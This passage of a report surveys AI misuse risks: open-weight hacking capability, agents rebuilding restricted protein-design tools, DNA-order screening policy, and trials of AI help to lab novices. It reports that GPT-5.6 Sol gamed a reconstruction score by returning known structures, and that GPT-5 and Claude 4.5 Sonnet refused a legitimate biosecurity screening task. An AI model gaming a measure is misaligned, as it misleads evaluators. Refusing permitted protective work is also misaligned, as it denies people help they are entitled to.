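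Open-weight models were catching up during the same months. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack, which no model had done before April. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded six or seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberate way in, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected organisations.

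Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a 29 September post by Anthropic researchers, reports that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that Zhipu had released it without meaningful safeguards. The post treats this as the end of the head start that Project Glasswing had provided. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. But Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, and Epoch's figure for the lag, six to seven months, is close to Anthropic's five.

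Anthropic reports that defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best available evidence that a head start of a few months can be useful. The count does not show how many attacks the programme prevented, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to build working exploits before users had received the update.

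### Rebuilding restricted biological tools

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. Some developers describe a tool in a scientific paper but keep its code and trained model private, either to sell access or to prevent misuse. This form of managed access works only if outsiders cannot build a substitute from the paper.

In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio tested this by asking coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, to recreate selected functions of three tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). One was a closed-source program for designing molecules, which the researchers did not name. The other two were ProteinMPNN, which proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein shapes. The code for these two is public, so the researchers could compare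 the agents' versions with the originals.

They tested four agents, two of which, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, run on open-weight models. A fifth, Claude Fable 5, refused the task. Each agent received the training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text, and worked for up to twelve hours on one graphics processor without internet access. Each had three attempts at each tool under each condition, making 72 attempts in all. The score was the rebuilt tool's performance on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original's. The table gives the averages for agents that had the full paper.

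| Agent | Closed-source molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, but not a genuine reproduction |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

All four agents essentially matched the closed-source tool, and the best ones matched or approached ProteinMPNN. None clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on that task, but it did so by returning known protein structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. By comparison, it took dozens of academics to retrain the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold2 from scratch.

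Publishing less detail offered little protection. For ProteinMPNN, the four agents scored an average of 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. For the closed-source tool, the full paper made no useful difference, probably because the agents were already close to the maximum score.

Skill at reconstruction may not be the only reason for the high scores. The agents may have learned ProteinMPNN's public code during training, and an automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. It found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool, which is the most similar of the three to a restricted tool. But that tool was also the simplest, and its score measured only whether the proposed molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would work as intended. Scores above 100% show that an agent did better on one measure, which doesn't mean it built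 a better tool.

The failure to rebuild RFdiffusion3 is weak evidence that complex tools are safe from reconstruction. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's original training code with the same time and hardware the agent had, the result also scored 0%. An agent with more time and hardware might do better.

The study's main lesson for managed access is that keeping a tool's code private does not guarantee control over what the tool can do. However, the study gave every agent the training data, so it did not test what happens when a developer withholds that too. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest more work on controlling dangerous data, but restricting data would help only where outsiders could not collect the same material from public sources.

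The results also complicate researchers' earlier view that chatbots mainly help novices and specialised biological tools mainly help experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe this view in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* and warn that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful specialised tools. A person might then need less AI expertise to obtain such a tool, but would still need biological knowledge and a laboratory to use its output.

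### Extending the delay or preparing for its end

Anderljung and Hazell say a capability should be restricted only when its misuse could do great harm, other ways to prevent that harm are weak, and there is a targeted way to restrict it. A tool for predicting new toxins fits these conditions better than a general chatbot, because it has fewer users and fewer harmless purposes.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restrictions on access cannot last. Governments can reasonably try to control whichever systems are currently the most advanced, because few organisations can afford the computing power to build them. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and that level becomes cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon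 needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to nearly anyone. During that time, defenders know what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest AI into widely used security software, screen DNA orders, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers delay open release of new capabilities and by improving forecasts so that preparation can begin earlier. So Toner supports temporary restriction and objects mainly to treating it as a permanent solution.

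In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than on restricting access. They call restriction brittle because it relies on a single point of control, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They also expect restrictions to expand, because a government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish.

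Kapoor and Narayanan support their argument with the history of computer security. The US government once used export controls to limit encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later rolled the limits back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet years were painful, when fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites.

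Supporters of restriction can reply that society could tolerate the harm from those attacks while learning from them, but not the harm from an engineered pandemic, and that defenders adapt slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, as saying that a ransomware gang changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that the US government has been poor at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

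On biology, they answer that governments can already strengthen controls on the other things an attacker needs, such as materials and equipment, and that these controls work regardless of which model the attacker used. Toner answers the same objection less optimistically, arguing that if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, the buffer may be too short to prevent great damage, but that a permanent restriction would probably fail as well.

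Restrictions can also deprive defenders of useful tools. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI developers keep open-weight models as a reserve, since the June directive showed how quickly they could lose access to American models.

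US policy in 2026 mostly restricted closed models. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models does not cover open ones. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. A US ban would have had limited reach anyway, because the best open-weight models come from China.

These authors all accept some short-term restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan say that it might help briefly, and that testing models before release could give defenders time. The authors disagree about how long to keep restrictions in place and how much to spend on them. Both probably depend on the field. Project Glasswing suggests that software companies can find and repair many flaws in five months. New vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring usually take years, so a five-month delay is worth less in biology unless preparation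 starts before the capability arrives. Toner judged that models able to help novices create known pathogens were already foreseeable enough for that preparation to begin.

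## Does screening of DNA orders still catch dangerous sequences?

Up-to-date screening software still catches most of the dangerous DNA sequences in published tests, including ones that AI tools have redesigned. The larger weakness is that many suppliers screen badly or not at all, and the US rules issued in November 2026 do not require all of them to screen. A buyer refused by one company may therefore find another that does not check orders.

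### Why made-to-order DNA is a control point

Biologists often buy DNA instead of extracting it from an organism. A customer sends a company the sequence, a string of chemical letters called bases, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Vaccine developers and cancer researchers depend on this service. But a virus is little more than a short genome in a protein shell, and the genome sequences of many dangerous viruses are public. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 bases, compared with about 3 billion in the human genome. When scientists first built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, the work cost $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

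The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published an essay by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. With research partners, they compared more than 200 places where someone could obstruct a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic virus requires it. A DNA order also reveals far more about its purpose than buying a petri dish does, and long DNA is difficult to make, so only about 200 companies sell it.

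Screening DNA orders can miss someone who already has a live pathogen, because they can modify it without building a genome. IFP considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as DNA synthesis. Anyone who buys dangerous DNA also still needs the laboratory skill to use it.

Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented. The evidence on screening comes from tests of the software, test purchases and models of how an attacker might behave.

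### The two checks

Sequence screening compares each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is a known hazard, the software flags the order for review. In customer screening, a supplier may check the customer's name against watchlists at sign-up and confirm their employer and email address. If the customer then orders a flagged sequence, staff look for publications, patents or grants that would explain the need for it, and may ask for documents such as a biosafety approval.

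The two checks depend on each other because many people have good reasons to order dangerous sequences. A vaccine laboratory may need part of the virus it is working against, and sequence screening will correctly flag the order even though the purpose is harmless. The software can also be wrong about the sequence. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) cites a test of BLAST, a general program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly reported a similarity to a pathogen or toxin. Because real attackers are so rare, nearly every flagged order comes from a legitimate customer, and reviewing these orders costs money.

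Most of the expense of screening comes from checking customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates of £0.10 per order for sequence screening and £0.95 for customer screening. For an order that the software has flagged, these rise to £0.53 and £73.

### A gap, a repair and a second test

Screening software flags DNA orders that resemble known dangerous sequences, but AI can make resemblance a less reliable guide to what a protein does. A gene is an instruction for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a working shape. AI design tools can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape. If the new protein still worked, it might be as harmful as the original without resembling it closely enough for the software to flag.

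In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and co-authors used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, then ran the results through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The software missed some of the redesigned versions. Its developers then updated it, and Khan and Thorat report that the update raised detection to 97%.

A buyer might also order parts of a gene instead of the whole, which gives the software less to compare. The follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested four tools that had received the earlier updates. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences for proteins of concern, nearly all redesigned by AI, into about 700,000 short pieces. They did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences, then ran all the pieces through the tools. If a tool flagged any piece of a sequence,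 they counted the whole sequence as flagged.

They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises both missed hazards and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of hazardous sequences the tool flagged, FN the number it missed, TN the number of harmless sequences it passed, and FP the number it wrongly flagged. A perfect tool scores 1 and a tool that guesses scores about 0. For example, a tool that caught 90 of 100 hazardous sequences and wrongly flagged 10 of 100 harmless ones would score 0.8. If it caught 75 and wrongly flagged 25, it would score 0.5.

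Two of the four tools, unmodified, performed about as well on most of the pieces as on whole sequences. The third missed too many hazardous pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of the third and fourth did better, but the differences between tools remained large. Scores on one set of short pieces ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software matters a good deal.

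The redesigned sequences in the study were ones that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. The study therefore measured how much detection the tools lose when a sequence arrives in parts, not the overall chance of catching a redesigned protein. Several of its authors work for organisations that develop screening tools or sell DNA. Their involvement gave the researchers access to working products and got the faults repaired, but an outside group is freer to publish an embarrassing result.

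All these tests took place on computers, so they don't show whether the redesigned proteins would work. Ikonomova and colleagues (2025), including Wittmann, investigated this in a laboratory using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Their results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that the updated software misses it. This is probably the strongest reason to think that the updated software is adequate for now. But the experiment covered only a few proteins, which may not behave like toxins, and it dates from May 2025, which is a long time ago given how quickly AI changes.

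Wittmann and colleagues expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve. If a future tool can reliably produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, today's software will not detect them, and another update of the same kind may not help.

General AI agents also make screening harder because they can operate specialised tools for people who could not do so themselves. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening procedures may be inadequate against such agents without further repairs. They also conclude that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because of advances in assembling genomes from short pieces. Monrad and Schmitt, who championed screening in the IFP essay five months earlier, now say they would give it lower priority if it proved less robust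 than they had hoped.

### Screening by function

The proposed successor to similarity screening would predict what a sequence does. In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue that this is feasible because working proteins are rare. A protein must fold stably and hold the right atoms in the right positions. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may succeed. These constraints leave patterns in working proteins, including those that never existed in nature, and AI models can learn these patterns.

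A supplier also only has to rule out a limited set of harmful functions, rather than determine everything a protein does, so developers could train a small model for each harmful function. Abel and colleagues suggest starting with protein toxins, whose workings scientists understand relatively well, then moving on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells, and leaving more complex functions, such as interference with the immune system, until later.

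False alarms could limit this approach. If a supplier ran 50 specialised models that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless orders, independently of one another, about 40% of harmless orders would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Abel and colleagues therefore suggest combining the predictions of several models into one profile.

Training data is a harder problem because developers need examples of altered proteins that remain harmful, and a collection of these would itself be dangerous if it leaked. Abel and colleagues propose that a few secure institutions hold the data, while suppliers receive only the finished model or send their orders to a hosted service. Even a good model may fail on short pieces, because a fragment can be too small to reveal the function of the whole. In that case, a supplier would also have to consider the customer and the rest of the order.

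Some existing tools already include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues found no system ready for use that could judge an unfamiliar sequence by its function or by the context of the order. Such systems are the known successor to screening by similarity, but there is no date for when they will be ready. The delay matters less as long as design tools rarely produce working proteins that differ greatly from natural ones.

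### Cheaper customer checks

AI is already useful for checking customers, which is largely a matter of searching public records. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models 41 profiles of real researchers, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The models had to verify each person's employer, type of institution and email address, search sanctions lists, and look for earlier work that would explain the order. A human reviewer then decided whether to ship the order, reject it or ask for more information.

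The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly decided whether to flag a detail in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. Checking each customer cost $1.18 with the model's help and $14.04 without it. Nearly all of the saving was in staff time, because a person needed 15.6 minutes to do the whole check but little more than one minute to review the model's findings. The search itself cost about ten cents.

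IFP estimates that a typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210. The manual check would add 7% to 20% to that price, and the assisted check at most 2%. Neither figure includes the time spent writing to customers whose records leave doubts, which may be the most expensive part of a difficult case.

The comparison somewhat favoured the models, because Acelas and colleagues refined the models' instructions repeatedly, while the two experts, who were also co-authors, received no special training for the task. With 41 profiles, the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points. Every profile belonged to someone with a public record of publications, patents or other work. Students, technicians and staff of new companies often have no such record, so they may wait longer for approval. Researchers from poorer countries whose institutions have little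 presence online may also wait longer.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the customers were honest. Acelas and colleagues ran one small trial with an invented customer. All ten combinations of model and search tools caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the customer's false employer as genuine. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a supplier can infer little about accuracy on impostors from accuracy on real researchers. Acelas and colleagues want a person to keep the final decision.

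OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet could not take part because their safeguards against misuse often led them to refuse the screening task on biosecurity grounds, even though the task was meant to prevent misuse.

### How many suppliers need to screen

Good screening tools help only if suppliers use them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, but outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. The total is higher than IFP's count of 200, probably because it includes companies that sell only short pieces of DNA.

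Test purchases suggest that the gaps are real. With the FBI's knowledge, a team led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA of hazardous agents, and most of the suppliers sent it, including members of the consortium. The consortium replied that the system had worked as intended. IFP acknowledges that experts disputed the methods of a 2025 study with similar findings. But it also cites several unpublished studies, which outsiders cannot check, including one that its authors helped to run. It says these too found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer.

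IFP argues that DNA suppliers have a financial incentive to skip screening. Screening costs the supplier money but benefits society as a whole, and a company that skips it can charge less. Without good records, investigators would also struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it.

To estimate how much screening coverage would be enough, IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model that follows an attacker through a series of steps. An attacker who is not deterred before ordering can succeed by identifying a supplier that does not screen, by happening to choose one at random, or by placing an order that a screening supplier fails to catch. If a supplier refuses the order, it may alert the police, and an attacker who remains free may give up or try again.

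In this model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% hardly changes the attacker's chances, but the benefit rises rapidly once the share passes 50% to 60%. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It treats 80% as a goal to work towards, because nothing special happens at exactly 80%.

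A simplified calculation shows why the benefit rises so unevenly. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and e the chance that their screening catches a dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random then ships the order with probability s = 1 − ce. If a refusal ends the attempt with probability d, because the buyer gives up or the police intervene, and the buyer otherwise tries again, the chance P of eventually succeeding satisfies P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P. This gives

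P = s / [s + (1 − s)d].

The table uses invented values, with e = 90% throughout. In the last column, if any supplier does not screen orders, the buyer finds one in half of the attempts.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of success if half of refusals end the attempt | If one refusal in ten ends it | If half of refusals end it, but the buyer can often tell who screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 95% |
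| 50% | 71% | 92% | 87% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% | 18% |

As coverage rises, a buyer meets more refusals, and each one carries a risk for the buyer. If refusals had no consequences (d = 0), a patient buyer would eventually succeed at any level of coverage. The case for an 80% target therefore depends heavily on what happens after a supplier refuses an order.

IFP supports its view of deterrence with the example of LoJack, a radio transmitter that owners began hiding in their cars in the 1980s so that police could find the cars if they were stolen. By IFP's account, car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected and so every theft became riskier. IFP argues that DNA suppliers that screen orders will likewise protect those that don't, as long as buyers cannot tell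 which ones screen.

The comparison supports the general idea better than it supports a specific number. LoJack apparently worked at 2% coverage, but in IFP's own model, DNA screening has almost no benefit at 10% or 20%. One likely reason is that car thieves steal repeatedly, so a small risk per theft adds up, while someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful order and may care less about prison. A transmitter in a stolen car also leads police to the thief after the theft, whereas a DNA supplier that neither screens nor keeps records gives police nothing to trace. Customer checks are also harder to hide than a transmitter, because customers notice when a company asks them for documents.

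GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints an appeal to US lawmakers to require both screening and recordkeeping, so that investigators could trace a sequence that had passed screening. The letter argues that knowing that sequences could be traced would itself deter misuse. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter with IFP. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

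IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen DNA orders, because such lists point attackers towards the others. But honest customers need to know which suppliers meet a standard, so *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) recommends an EU register of compliant suppliers. A law that binds every supplier would largely remove this conflict, because a list would then reveal little to attackers.

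### The law in December 2026

The United States published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screened orders, but it let those companies attest to their own screening. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, stricter requirements were due on 13 October 2026, including screening shorter sequences and having a way to detect separate orders that could be combined into a hazard.

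That date passed before officials replaced the framework. In May 2025, President Trump had ordered them to revise or replace it within 90 days. The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening appeared on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

The new policy replaces self-certification with outside checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards, verify screening software, and test both the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks. Approved suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violations can cost a scientist federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit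 that works on nuclear and biological risks.

The policy still applies only to people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding. *A risk-based framework* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no such funding, and the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers with bad intentions either. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but a company with only private customers has little reason to. The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Funded scientists need the list to comply, but IFP warned against this kind of disclosure.

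Only legislation can reach the remaining suppliers. NTI names two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and wants Congress to merge them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced. The act would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, and would add audits and simulated attacks. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next one.

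| Place | Measure | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their custom | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | All suppliers to US customers | Bill, not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | Proposed December 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |
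| United Kingdom | Mandatory screening, a priority in a 2025 government strategy | Suppliers | No mandate by June 2026 |
| New Zealand | Legislation on screening | Suppliers | Introduced by June 2026 |

The EU proposal would require suppliers to verify that customers have a legitimate need for products of concern and to report suspicious transactions. Peresson and Stadler cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND Europe that mandatory screening across the EU would bring €4.6 billion a year in benefits, about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent. Voluntary measures would bring €193 million. For the UK, IFP cites a return of £3.50 per pound spent. All these figures depend on estimates of how likely an attack or accident is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood. They cannot be checked against past attacks with synthetic DNA because there have been none.

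Many DNA suppliers are outside the US and the EU, which limits what these laws can achieve. By IFP's count, 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the US, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Universal mandates in the US and the EU would cover 36%, well below the range where IFP's model shows large gains. Adding China would bring the total to 69%, so reaching that range would still require screening by suppliers elsewhere. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces of DNA, so covering those companies is harder.

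Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the American rules may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, so that they can keep access to US customers. IFP found that at least one German supplier had already begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, could eventually allow buyers to bypass suppliers altogether. Few are in use so far, but the sequences they can make are getting longer. The US policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, and the EU draft also covers such devices. Existing machines are harder to deal with. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), reports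 that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that the US policy leaves them out. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will receive enough money for its new duties. Monrad and colleagues, who consider secure benchtop machines essential to their plan, could not find anyone who works on the problem full-time.

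## Does the need for laboratory skill still hold back untrained people?

Most untrained people still failed at laboratory work in mid-2025, with or without help from AI. In the largest trial so far, nine of 153 beginners completed the main set of tasks. A later analysis traced many of the failures to poor plans and wrong advice from the AI models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The need for skill is therefore probably a weaker barrier than the trial's main result suggests, but how much weaker is uncertain.

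### Why practical skill counts as a barrier

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many biosecurity specialists count on the lack of it to stop amateurs who have instructions for making a pathogen but have never worked in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025) object in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that some safety assessments of AI models make the same assumption, which they think may create a false sense of security.

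The evidence that the need for laboratory skill is still a barrier comes largely from the history of weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet attempt to produce an anthrax weapon at a plant in Kazakhstan. The staff had detailed protocols and samples but still needed five years. Scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon had to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took years of further experiments. Some of the necessary knowledge was held by the original team as a whole, so no single member could have passed it on.

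Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the need for laboratory skill, because beginners cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and even correct advice does not give them the skill to follow it. Governments can also make the laboratory work harder. Export controls force a secret programme to combine equipment from different sources, and the pieces may not work well together. Fear of an inspection can lead its staff to stop work, move equipment and destroy records.

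Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, take nearly the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose failures that no document describes. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

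But those graduates had teachers, so they are weak evidence of what someone can learn alone and in secret. The Soviet case is also limited evidence, because a state that wants large stocks of a stable weapon faces problems that a smaller attack might not. Brent and McKelvey point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can achieve, but living material can die or become contaminated in ways that chemicals do not.

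### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. For eight weeks from late June 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory.

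The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without those safeguards. The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. The people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI.

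The main measure was whether participants completed all three of the cell, cloning and virus tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of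 detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There was some sign that AI helped with the smaller steps. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached each of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, except the final completion of cloning. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). A statistical model of how far participants progressed estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI had helped, depending on the task.

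Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial to compensate for the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Still, it suggests a modest benefit and makes an average effect much above 2.6-fold unlikely for those models and users.

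The researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn such work from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos can apparently teach some of the tacit skills that writing cannot, so part of the barrier was already weak before chatbots arrived. But the cloning and virus tasks proved much harder than expected.

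### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in tests that needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems and could consult several models. Most reported little difficulty with the models' safeguards.

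The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. This is a large gain, to about three and a half times the unassisted level. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

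Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight question sets. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets where the two groups could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers.

A novice can complete a computer-based task by passing on a correct answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, they must still carry out the instructions themselves, and one slip can waste days of work. Wrong advice is also harder to recognise there, because a beginner whose experiment fails may not know whether the instructions were wrong or they made a mistake in following them.

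The two studies also differed in what the unassisted group had to find out. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI did not help on one set of questions, a long virology problem on which novices averaged 53% with AI and 58% without it. Everyone had received the scientific paper behind the problem, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants mainly had to read rather than search. If so, AI's advantage shrinks when people already have good instructions, as Active Site's participants did when they found suitable videos. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for participants.

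Brent and McKelvey's test has a similar limitation. They questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. But Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, whereas Active Site's beginners often could not.

### Bad plans and unskilled hands

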